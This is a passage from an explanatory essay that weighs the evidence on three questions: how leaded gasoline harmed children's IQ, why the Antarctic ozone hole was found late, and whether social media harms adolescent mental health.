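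From 1976 to 1980, government survey teams tested the blood of a nationally representative sample of Americans. Over those years, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by about 50 percent, and average blood lead fell by 37 percent, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL.

This was much more than Kehoe's figures implied. If people took in only a twentieth as much lead from air as from food and drink, air supplied about 5 percent of the total. Halving the lead in air should have reduced their intake by 2 or 3 percent. Even if the lungs absorbed lead four times as efficiently as the gut, the reduction would have been only about 8 percent. The likely explanation is that lead from exhaust also settled on crops, soil and household dust, so people swallowed some of it.

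Other sources of lead were declining too, including the solder in food cans, so the survey alone did not prove that gasoline caused the whole fall. But later phase-outs had similar results. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that when Shanghai began removing lead from gasoline in 1997, the proportion of children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL dropped from 57.8 to 25.7 percent in a year. Average blood lead may have fallen less sharply, because a moderate drop can bring many children below the cutoff, but a change that fast is hard to attribute to old paint or pipes.

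In the American survey, nearly 80 percent of children under six had blood lead levels above 10 µg/dL, and 99.8 percent had levels above 5. The harm went unnoticed because investigators could find almost no American children without substantial lead exposure to compare with the rest.

### Lead in children's teeth

In 1943 Randolph Byers reported lasting behavior problems in 20 children with a history of lead poisoning, an early clue that lead could harm children who seemed well. Lead industry officials offered him research money, then threatened to sue him when he refused it, and the work did not continue.

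In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and pediatrician, needed a way to measure children's past exposure to lead. Blood lead mainly reflects exposure in the last month or two, so a normal blood test at age seven does not rule out heavy exposure at age two. Teeth retain lead for much longer. Needleman and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren near Boston and measured the lead in the dentine, the layer under the enamel. In a paper published in 1979, they compared 58 children with high levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had symptoms of lead poisoning.

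The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of language and attention. None of 39 other factors the team examined explained the difference. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, also rated 2,146 children on problems such as distractibility. These problems were more common at each higher level of lead.

Critics questioned how Needleman's team had chosen 158 children from such a large sample and whether it had fully allowed for family background. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. An EPA expert panel initially concluded that his results neither supported nor refuted an effect at low exposure. He reanalyzed the data, and the agency's scientific advisers eventually accepted the work. A 1991 misconduct inquiry, which Kovarik says lawyers for Ethyl had suggested, also ended in his favor.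 Still, one small study could not settle the question, and other researchers had to repeat it with different children.

### The pooled analysis

The most important synthesis, *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005), combined seven studies from the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. These studies followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy until they took an IQ test between about 5 and 10 years old.

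Confounding was a real problem. Children with more lead often had mothers with less education and lower IQ scores, and their homes offered less stimulation. After the investigators adjusted for these factors and birth weight, the estimated effect of lead shrank by about 40 percent, but a substantial effect remained. The result follows a logarithmic curve:

IQ points lost = 2.7 × ln(higher blood lead ÷ lower blood lead)

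Each doubling of blood lead therefore costs about 1.9 points, whatever the starting level, so the first few micrograms do the most damage:

| Increase in blood lead (µg/dL) | Estimated IQ loss |
|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 points |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 points |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 points |

A study comparing children with blood lead levels of 10 and 20 µg/dL would have found a difference of only 1.9 IQ points and missed the 3.9 points that both groups had already lost. Comparing exposed children with each other therefore hid even more of lead's effect on IQ than it would have if the damage rose in a straight line with exposure.

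The evidence is thinnest at the lowest levels, since only 103 children had blood lead that always stayed below 7.5 µg/dL. Claire Ernhart, originally one of the investigators, objected that three of the four ways of measuring blood lead gave no significant result at these levels. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had agreed beforehand to focus on whichever measure best predicted IQ, which was the blood test taken closest to the IQ test. That rule limited the number of comparisons, though choosing the best predictor can slightly exaggerate an effect. The curve also cannot continue to zero, where the formula would give an infinite loss of IQ. But dropping any one of the seven studies changed the estimate by less than 15 percent, and experiments on rodents and monkeys also found that lead impaired learning.

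These results overturned the idea that children were safe below 60 µg/dL. American health authorities lowered their level of concern in steps from 60 before 1970 to 10 in 1991, and since 2021 they have used a reference value of 3.5 µg/dL. They do not regard any level as safe.

### Estimates of the total damage

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. A doctor would not notice such a loss in one child, although even a small fall in the average pushes many more people into the lowest range. The loss also did not show in national test results, because IQ scores were rising for other reasons and test publishers periodically reset the average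 to 100.

The estimate of 824 million lost IQ points covers childhood lead from every source, although people often attribute all of it to gasoline. There were no national blood surveys before 1976, so McFarland and colleagues estimated earlier blood levels from gasoline sales, assuming that the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993 also held before then. It may not have, because lead paint and soldered cans were more common in earlier years. They also applied the results of the 2005 pooled analysis, which were based mainly on blood tests at about school age, to blood levels from ages one to five. That analysis found an effect about a quarter smaller for lead measured in early childhood, so the total could be too high by a similar proportion.

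A follow-up study, *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population* (McFarland, Reuben and Hauer, 2025), attributed about 151 million extra cases of mental disorder to lead, as Healio's *An estimated 151 million psychiatric cases in US attributed to lead exposure* (2024) reports. This figure is much less certain than the IQ estimate. It depends on the assumption that published associations between lead and mental illness are causal. Popular Science's *Childhood leaded gasoline exposure damaged Americans' mental health* also notes that the researchers did not track mental illness over time, but scaled up small studies to the whole country.

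Global estimates vary even more. In 2023 Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019, and that lead killed 5.5 million adults that year through heart disease and stroke. The Global Burden of Disease project attributes about 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead. Much of the gap exists because the project mainly counts deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, while the World Bank estimate also counts deaths from other damage lead may do to the heart and arteries. Both estimates cover lead from all sources, and by then most exposure came from sources such as battery recycling, paint and cookware.

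### The phase-out

The EPA cut the lead limit for American gasoline to 0.1 grams per gallon in January 1986, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect ten years later. By then the average blood lead of young children had fallen from 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s to 3.6 µg/dL. China and most of the European Union ended sales in 2000, and governments agreed on a worldwide phase-out at a summit in South Africa in 2002. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

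The American ban exempted aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats. Leaded gasoline is now used mainly in small piston-engine planes, many of which need high-octane fuel to prevent knock (jets burn unleaded kerosene). In 2023 the EPA formally concluded that lead from these planes contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. American regulators and the aviation industry aim to replace the fuel by the end of 2030.

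## Why was the Antarctic ozone hole missed, and how was it found?

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, eleven years before anyone published evidence of a large loss. By 1974, ground stations had been measuring ozone for decades and a satellite had been measuring it for four years. But scientists expected a slow, worldwide loss that would begin high in the stratosphere. The actual loss was fast and occurred lower down, over Antarctica in spring. Several of the people who first saw signs of it suspected a faulty instrument.

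### What scientists expected after 1974

James Lovelock, who had found CFCs in the air on his 1971 voyage, wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". He was right about poisoning, the kind of danger people usually looked for, because the concentrations were far too low.

After Molina and Rowland's paper, scientists expected ozone loss to appear first about 40 kilometers up, where ozone naturally varies little. Because there is not much ozone at that height, they expected the total amount overhead to fall by only about 1 percent per decade, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) by Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on NASA's satellite measurements.

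An ozone loss of 1 percent per decade would have been very hard to detect. In *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999), Joe Farman, who ran the British Antarctic Survey's ozone measurements, said that nobody could keep a long ozone record accurate to better than 2 or 3 percent. The loss would take 20 to 30 years to exceed that error. By about 1980 the models predicted an eventual loss of only a few percent, and interest faded. When someone did report a trend, people usually blamed a faulty instrument or a mistake in the calculations.

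Antarctica also seemed one of the last places to look, because scientists expected ozone loss to appear first over the tropics. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out that many predictions accepted as estimates for the whole world came from models of the atmosphere at 30 degrees north.

### The record at Halley Bay

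Britain had measured ozone regularly since 1957 at two Antarctic stations, Halley Bay and Argentine Islands (Farman, 1977, *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*). The stations used Dobson spectrophotometers, which compare two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight. Ozone absorbs one strongly and the other weakly, so the ratio between them shows how much ozone is overhead.

Scientists report the total ozone overhead in Dobson units (DU). One unit is the amount that would form a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimeters thick at standard temperature and pressure. Halley's usual October value of about 300 DU was therefore equivalent to a layer about 3 millimeters thick.

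In 1977 the survey hired a young physicist, Jonathan Shanklin, who worked through a backlog of readings on paper. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from the British research funder UKRI, he wanted to reassure visitors at an open day that spray cans and the supersonic airliner Concorde were not harming the ozone layer. He compared that year's readings with those from a decade earlier, expecting them to match, but the October values were lower.

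Farman had good reason to doubt that this meant anything. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. When the vortex breaks up in spring, ozone-rich air flows in from outside. The October average therefore depends on when the vortex breaks up, and a late breakup lowers it even if nothing is destroying ozone. Farman had looked for trends between January and March, when ozone varies least and a small year-round loss would have been easiest to find, but the real loss occurred only in spring.

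The October values kept falling. In early 1982 Shanklin took a new instrument to Halley and ran it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. In *Interview of Jon Shanklin* (Norton, 1999), he described errors he had to remove from the data, such as observers writing down the station's kitchen time instead of universal time. These could spoil individual readings, but they could hardly lower the October values year after year while leaving March unchanged.

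In November 1984 Shanklin wrote a three-page draft to persuade Farman and their colleague Brian Gardiner. Farman still found monthly averages unconvincing, because of the timing of the breakup. A comparison of the last readings before the polar night with the first after it impressed him more. For about twenty years the two had been much the same, but now ozone was far lower after the winter than before it. He and Gardiner went back to the readings taken directly from the sun, which are the most reliable, and checked the instrument's calibration tests. Farman later told Norton that the delay had helped in one way, because by then the loss was too large to need a statistical test, whereas a year or two earlier the data would have confused them.

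They submitted their paper to *Nature* on Christmas Eve. The chemical company ICI saw it before publication and objected to the passage blaming CFCs, but Farman kept the passage in. He recalled one referee saying that the result was impossible, but that if it was true the journal had better publish it.

The paper appeared in May 1985. The October average at Halley had fallen from about 300 DU to about 200, a loss of roughly a third. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) dates the start of the decline to about 1975, so ozone fell about thirty times as fast as the predicted 1 percent per decade.

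A graph in the paper showed ozone falling as CFCs rose. Shanklin told Norton that he and his colleagues had adjusted the axes to make the curves match, which they probably should not have done. Many things rose steadily in those years, so the match was weak evidence that CFCs were the cause. The winds and temperatures over Antarctica had not changed in a way that could explain the loss, which was more persuasive.

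Shigeru Chubachi had already found low ozone in the spring of 1982 at Syowa, a Japanese station in Antarctica. He presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984, but few people noticed. According to a reader's comment on a blog post about the discovery, other participants told him to check his calibration. Syowa is sometimes inside the polar vortex and sometimes outside it, and Chubachi had only one year of detailed measurements, so he could not show that ozone was declining from year to year.

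### Did NASA's software throw the data away?

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, so people wondered why NASA had not found the hole first. In the popular account, NASA's software rejected the low values as errors, and nobody noticed until NASA reprocessed the data after reading the British paper. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at another NASA institute who had told this story many times himself, concluded in a 2017 blog post, *What did NASA know?*, that it was mostly true but left out what the satellite team had already noticed.

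The satellite measured sunlight that the atmosphere scattered back into space. Different vertical arrangements of ozone can produce nearly the same signal, so the software needed a plausible arrangement to start from. According to Bhartia and McPeters, it used 21 standard profiles containing between 200 and 650 DU. It could not reliably calculate values far outside this range, so it flagged them but kept them in the files.

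Processing ran about nine months late because computers were slow and the team had no digital link for transferring the data. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the October 1983 readings in June 1984 and noticed the large number of flagged readings over Antarctica within hours. The instrument was well past its one-year design life, so the scientists first suspected a fault but soon ruled it out.

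Next they compared the satellite's values with readings from the American station at the South Pole. The station's readings were about 300 DU, which was normal and almost twice the satellite's figure. These readings were wrong, and the station's scientists withdrew them in 1986. Schmidt says the operator had used the wrong channels on the instrument. Farman doubted this when Norton put it to him, because he thought using the wrong channels would have produced nonsense rather than believable values.

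Halley's readings could have resolved the contradiction, but they were not in the volumes that the world ozone data center in Canada sent to researchers. Farman told Norton he saw no point in sending raw figures he would later have to correct, and admitted his group had also been a little lazy. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new readings directly to the satellite team, which agreed with the satellite's. That December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague in August 1985.

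Shanklin had asked NASA about the low values more than a year earlier. On 10 October 1983 he wrote to a balloon research group at NASA's Wallops center that Halley was recording about 200 DU. He asked whether satellite data confirmed this and whether the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. The group forwarded the letter to a colleague at Wallops, but there is no record that anyone told the satellite team, which worked at a different center. The team would not process the relevant data for another eight months anyway. Shanklin says in a comment under Schmidt's post that he also wrote to the NASA office that coordinated ground readings with satellite passes, and that "fortunately there was no reply."

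Farman was much harsher about NASA. In a British Library interview that another reader quotes under Schmidt's post, he says the software was flagging about 70 percent of the October data and nobody was told. He complains that NASA would spend millions of dollars launching a satellite but would not pay one person to look at the data, though he concedes that NASA had kept it.

The number of rejected readings matters. Suppose seven out of ten readings are 170 DU and the other three are 250 DU. The true average is 194 DU, but if the software leaves out the seven low readings, the average is 250 DU, and a map of the remaining data shows only a mild loss. Someone who knew that 70 percent of the readings were missing would have reason to distrust the map.

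### Where the accounts conflict

The December 1984 abstract shows that NASA's team had found the low ozone before the British paper appeared. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the data in June 1984, Norton gives July, and Schmidt says the processing began in August. All three dates are earlier than the abstract, so the disagreement does not affect this conclusion.

It matters more whether anyone had seen such low values before. Bhartia and McPeters say satellites had recorded values of about 200 DU over Antarctica since 1970, so Shanklin's figure would not have surprised an expert. Schmidt says nobody had recorded a value below 200 before 1983. Both could be right if the earlier values were at or just above 200. For Bhartia and McPeters, the important discovery was that ozone had been declining for years, which a single low reading could not show.

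The flags could not show the decline either. Suppose the lowest October value had been 280 DU in 1979 and had fallen by 20 DU a year. By 1983 it would have been 200 DU, a loss of more than a quarter, but still above 180 DU, the level at which Schmidt says the software set a flag. To see the decline, someone had to compare values from different years. NASA's reprocessed data later showed that the October minimum fell by about 40 percent between 1979 and 1985. The team had some excuse for not finding this sooner, because contamination had damaged the satellite's optics within a year of launch and NASA did not have a good correction until about 1983.

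Each version of the story suggests a different lesson. In the popular one, the lesson is not to let software discard surprising results. Bhartia and McPeters stress the need for good ground measurements to check satellites, while Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups. Farman wanted someone to be responsible for looking at the data. These are all sensible lessons, but the flags themselves probably caused little delay. By Bhartia and McPeters's dates, the October 1983 data went unprocessed for eight months, and the bad South Pole readings added about four months. After submitting the abstract, the team waited another eight months for the conference.

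Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, and Farman was criticizing a rival one, so their judgments of NASA may be biased. The abstract is better evidence than anyone's memory of what happened.

### Why chlorine destroys so much ozone in the Antarctic spring

The chlorine cycle that Molina and Rowland described could not explain the hole. The cycle needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere, where most of the Antarctic loss occurs. In addition, most of the chlorine there is bound in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not attack ozone. Farman told Norton that the chemistry his group first considered might have explained a loss of 10 or 15 percent, but not 30.

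In 1986 Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on clouds released the chlorine. The stratosphere is usually too dry for clouds, but inside the winter vortex the temperature falls below about −78°C, and thin clouds of nitric acid and water form. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two chlorine compounds react:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud particles. Nitrogen compounds normally turn active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate, so the chlorine stays active for longer when they are trapped in the clouds.

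Little more happens in the dark. When the sun returns in late winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, which destroy ozone through a different cycle:

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

The net result is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂, and both chlorine atoms can then react with more ozone. This cycle needs no single oxygen atoms. The second reaction requires two molecules of chlorine monoxide (ClO) to collide, so doubling the amount of ClO makes it four times as fast. This helps explain why the ozone loss grew so quickly once enough chlorine had built up.

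The reactions need both extreme cold and sunlight, which occur together in Antarctica for a few weeks each spring. The Arctic vortex is usually warmer and breaks up earlier, so the Arctic loses less ozone.

### The flights of 1987

Two other explanations were still credible in 1985. Some scientists thought air containing little ozone was rising from the lower atmosphere. Others thought solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone, and that these had sunk into the stratosphere. Shanklin argued that the Halley record already ruled out the solar cycle, because ozone had not fallen like this during earlier cycles. The satellite record was too short to test that.

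In August and September 1987, NASA led a campaign that flew instruments into the vortex from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. One of the aircraft was a research version of the U-2 spy plane, which could reach the altitude of the hole. The three explanations predicted different results:

| Explanation | Expected inside the vortex | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Air rising from below | More of the long-lived gases common near the ground | Less of them, because the air had been sinking |
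| Solar activity | High nitrogen oxides | Low nitrogen oxides |
| Chlorine and clouds | High chlorine monoxide where ozone was falling | Chlorine monoxide more than 100 times its usual level |

The timing was especially persuasive. In late August the aircraft found high chlorine monoxide inside the vortex, but ozone was still similar on both sides of the boundary. By mid-September, ozone had fallen by more than half where chlorine monoxide was high. If the aircraft had only been entering a different body of air, ozone should have differed in August too.

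### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs and similar chemicals, on 16 September 1987, the same day as one of the decisive flights. They therefore agreed to cut CFCs before scientists had published the evidence that settled the cause of the hole.

UKRI says the British discovery "led directly" to the treaty. Bhartia and McPeters say it arguably had no direct influence on the signing, because plans to phase out CFCs had begun earlier. The record partly supports them. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and governments had adopted a framework treaty on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the paper appeared. But the framework treaty set no limits on CFCs. The discovery probably helped negotiators agree on actual cuts, because they could hardly ignore a hole over Antarctica.

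UKRI also cites a 2015 analysis by the consulting firm Deloitte, estimating that without the discovery by Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin the protocol would have come five to ten years later. That delay seems too long. NASA's team was already due to present its map in Prague in August 1985, three months after the British paper. Schmidt thinks that NASA or another group would soon have announced the hole, with a similar effect on the negotiations. The British group did have a record going back to the 1950s, which the satellite could not provide. Without that record, scientists might have spent longer arguing about the solar cycle, but probably not five years longer.

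The 1987 agreement froze CFC use and then required developed countries to halve it by the end of the century. These limits would not have stopped chlorine from building up. The evidence from Antarctica had a clearer influence on the later amendments, which replaced the cuts with a full phase-out, completed worldwide by 2010. Shanklin credits the rapid political response to a striking picture of the hole, the link between ultraviolet light and cancer, and the availability of substitutes.

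Monitoring also helped enforce the treaty. When scientists found that CFC levels were falling more slowly than they should, they traced part of the problem to illegal production in China, and the Chinese government took action.

### Recovery so far

If countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These projections are from the 2022 international assessment, the latest completed, as reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The WMO also reports that ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the hole. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page.

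Recovery is hard to see from one year to the next, because the weather strongly affects the size of the hole. According to Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (2026), scientists define the hole as the area with less than 220 DU of ozone. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades. WMO (2026) puts the greatest shortfall of ozone that year at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010.

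The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that it reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. American government scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the peak level they reached in 2000.

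Because these swings are so large, scientists need many years of consistent measurements to distinguish recovery from weather. But the network that supplies these measurements is shrinking, and WMO warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

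## Does social media harm mental health, and why is the answer still disputed?

Specialists eventually agreed that thalidomide, asbestos, leaded gasoline and CFCs were harmful, but they still disagree about whether ordinary social media use has made adolescents as a group more depressed and anxious, and by how much. Hardly anyone disputes that some young people come to harm through social media, for example when classmates bully them or criminals blackmail them. In the largest experiments, adults who were paid to give up a platform for a few weeks felt slightly better. Researchers have run few such experiments on children, and experiments on individuals cannot show what would happen if a whole age group left together.

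### The rise in reported distress

The American government surveys high school students every two years. In 2011, 36 percent of girls said they had felt so sad or hopeless for at least two weeks that they stopped some of their usual activities. The figure was 57 percent in 2021 and 53 percent in 2023. Among boys, the figures for the same three years were 21, 29 and 28 percent.

Hospital records seem to show a similar rise, but they are less reliable. In 2011 the federal health department recommended screening teenage girls for depression every year, and in 2015 hospitals adopted a coding system that required them to record whether an injury was self-inflicted. In *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie (2024) examined hospital visits in New Jersey and concluded that changes like these explained much of the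 apparent increase in suicidal behavior.

Hospital coding cannot affect answers to an anonymous school questionnaire, although teenagers may have become more willing to admit that they feel sad. Deaths are harder to miscount, and the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021, so at least part of the decline in young people's mental health was real. But the suicide rate began rising when few teenagers had smartphones, and in much of Europe youth suicide stayed level or fell as teenagers there began using the same apps.

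### The case for harm

The psychologist Jean Twenge noticed that many measures of distress among American teenagers began rising around 2012, about when smartphone ownership reached half of Americans. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, extended the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He thinks that between 2010 and 2015 phones replaced much of the sleep, play and face-to-face company that children need. He argues that girls suffered more because they spent more time on apps where they compared their looks and popularity with others'. Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* credits him with a huge contribution in warning about the problem, and lists among his proposals no smartphones before 14 and no phones during the school day.

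The timing is weak evidence by itself because many other things changed in those years, and Farman's graph of ozone against CFCs was weak evidence for the same reason. In a 2019 analysis of more than 200,000 American and British adolescents, Twenge and Keith Campbell also compared heavy and light users of digital media. The heavy users were 48 to 171 percent more likely to be unhappy, or to have risk factors for suicide such as depression.

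### The case for small or unproven effects

In the same year, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar surveys. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) covered 355,358 adolescents. Researchers doing this kind of analysis must choose, for example, which questions count as well-being and which family circumstances to adjust for, and they can pick the combination that gives a striking result. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways and compared all the results. Technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being between adolescents. In one of the surveys, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being than technology use did.

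Both results can be correct, because they measure the size of the association differently. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users, and 13 percent of them are depressed, compared with 9 percent of the others. Heavy users are then 1.4 times as likely to be depressed, but heavy use explains only 0.4 percent of the variation in depression. Most heavy users aren't depressed and many light users are, so a teenager's social media use hardly helps to predict whether they are depressed. If the association were causal, though, heavy use would cause 4 extra cases of depression for every 100 heavy users.

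Twenge, Haidt and others replied that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and girls with boys, which would dilute any particular harm social media does to girls. This is a good objection to the 0.4 percent figure, but the more basic problem remains that a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made this point in her *Nature* review of Haidt's book. She argued that teenagers who are already struggling may turn to social media more, and that researchers had better evidence for other causes of distress, such as violence, discrimination and poverty at home. She doesn't defend the platforms as they are, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* quotes her asking how to design them to be safe and supportive.

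Studies that follow the same children over time should show whether social media use or depressive symptoms come first, but their results conflict. Taylor Heffer and colleagues (2019) found that depressive symptoms in adolescent girls predicted later social media use, but social media use did not predict later symptoms. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in nearly 12,000 American children followed from age 9 or 10. When a child's use went up, that child's depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, although the association was small.

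Age may be part of the explanation. In a 2022 British study by Orben, Przybylski and others, higher use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly at ages 11 to 13 in girls, at 14 and 15 in boys, and at 19 in both. The Royal Children's Hospital's *Why Early Adolescence Matters* reports that an Australian cohort study led its researchers to a similar view, and it supports waiting until children are older to open accounts. Another Australian study, described in AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026), linked moderate use to better well-being than either heavy use or none. That doesn't show that abstaining is harmful, since some teenagers without accounts may already have few friends.

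Official reviews of this evidence in 2023 reached compatible conclusions that sounded contradictory. A committee of the US National Academies said that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The Surgeon General said there was not enough evidence to call it sufficiently safe for children. They differed over whether harm or safety had to be proved, which was also the issue when Lenz told Grünenthal to stop selling thalidomide until someone had shown it to be safe. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence as largely correlational and the associations as often weak.

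### Experiments with leaving, and Facebook's arrival at colleges

Facebook spread through American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin measured how students' answers to a national health survey changed after Facebook reached their college, and compared this with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Anything that affected students everywhere would cancel out. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The students most prone to comparing themselves unfavorably with others seemed to suffer most.

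For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Deactivating freed about an hour a day. The group's well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who kept their accounts, and the group also knew less about the news.

Meta collaborated on a much larger version before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users. Allcott and colleagues reported its results on mood in 2025. Users who left for six weeks felt better than those who left for only one, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram effect came mostly from women under 25, but that comparison was not the planned main test.

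An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to ahead of about 54 percent of it, a change nobody would notice in a friend. But if 10 percent of a population is above some threshold for depression, a worsening of 0.085 standard deviations across that population would raise the share to about 11.6 percent.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the rise in distress Facebook could explain. If distress follows a bell curve, the increase from 36 to 53 percent among American girls corresponds to a shift of about 0.43 standard deviations. Facebook's effect of 0.085 is about a fifth of that. This comparison mixes different outcomes. Facebook in 2005 was also a website for college students, with no smartphone app, so its effect on a 13-year-old today could be considerably larger or smaller. Still, the effect would have to be several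 times as large as those in the experiments to account for most of the rise.

Smaller trials have produced conflicting results. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of people who gave up social media and found no significant change in positive or negative feelings or in life satisfaction, though many of the breaks were short. Emily Calvert and colleagues (2025) reported that symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter in 295 young adults who took a one-week break. But the participants had chosen to take the break and the study had no control group, so some might have improved anyway. Even in the randomized experiments, participants know whether they have left social media and may report feeling better because they expect to.

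### One person leaving and everyone leaving

When one student leaves Instagram, her friends still plan their evenings there. She may feel better because she no longer compares herself with other people's photographs, and worse because she is left out. An experiment on individuals measures only the combined effect, which includes a feeling of exclusion that she would not have if everybody left.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment that tried to separate these effects. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks, and told them that some of the offers would be carried out with real money. Current users gave these average answers:

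| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and others stay | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student leaves and some others do too | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participating students on campus leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted to keep the app as long as others had it, but would have paid for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Compared with the present situation, leaving alone would make the user worse off by the equivalent of $55, while leaving together would make them better off by $24. The difference, $79, is what other people's use of TikTok costs a student who is off it. An experiment that pays individuals to leave cannot detect this cost, because everyone else keeps using the app whether or not the participant does.

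Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's existence, but only 46 percent of Instagram users did. Students showed no such pattern for a maps app, which suggests that they were not just telling the researchers what they thought they wanted to hear about technology. The peer-reviewed version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), concludes that standard measures make these platforms look beneficial because they leave out the cost to nonusers. However, the study measured prices rather than depression, and its participants were adults.

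Studies of whole groups should capture effects that individual experiments miss. The college study did, because Facebook reached an entire campus at once and the survey included students who never joined. Its result of 0.085 is close to the 0.09 from paying individuals to leave, so this comparison shows no sign of a large group effect that the individual experiment missed. However, the two studies are more than a decade apart, and Facebook was a very different product by the time of the later one.

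School phone bans also apply to everyone at once. In *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, Saffer (2026) compared American states with and without bans, using a survey that reaches about 11,500 children aged 14 to 17 a year. He found no evidence so far that students' mental health had improved. He calls the results preliminary because there is little data from after the bans began, with 21 states enforcing them by the fall of 2025. The bans also don't restrict phone use in the evenings or on weekends. Orben and the epidemiologist Dan Lewer have planned a more direct test in Bradford, England, which will restrict social media for whole school year groups and compare them with others.

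### What the companies' own research found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and American authorities. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and that the research was meant to improve the product. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

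The company was right about the denominator. But the alarming figure and the reassuring ones all depend on teenagers' own opinions of what was affecting them, which people are not very good at judging. The surveys were a reason to investigate further.

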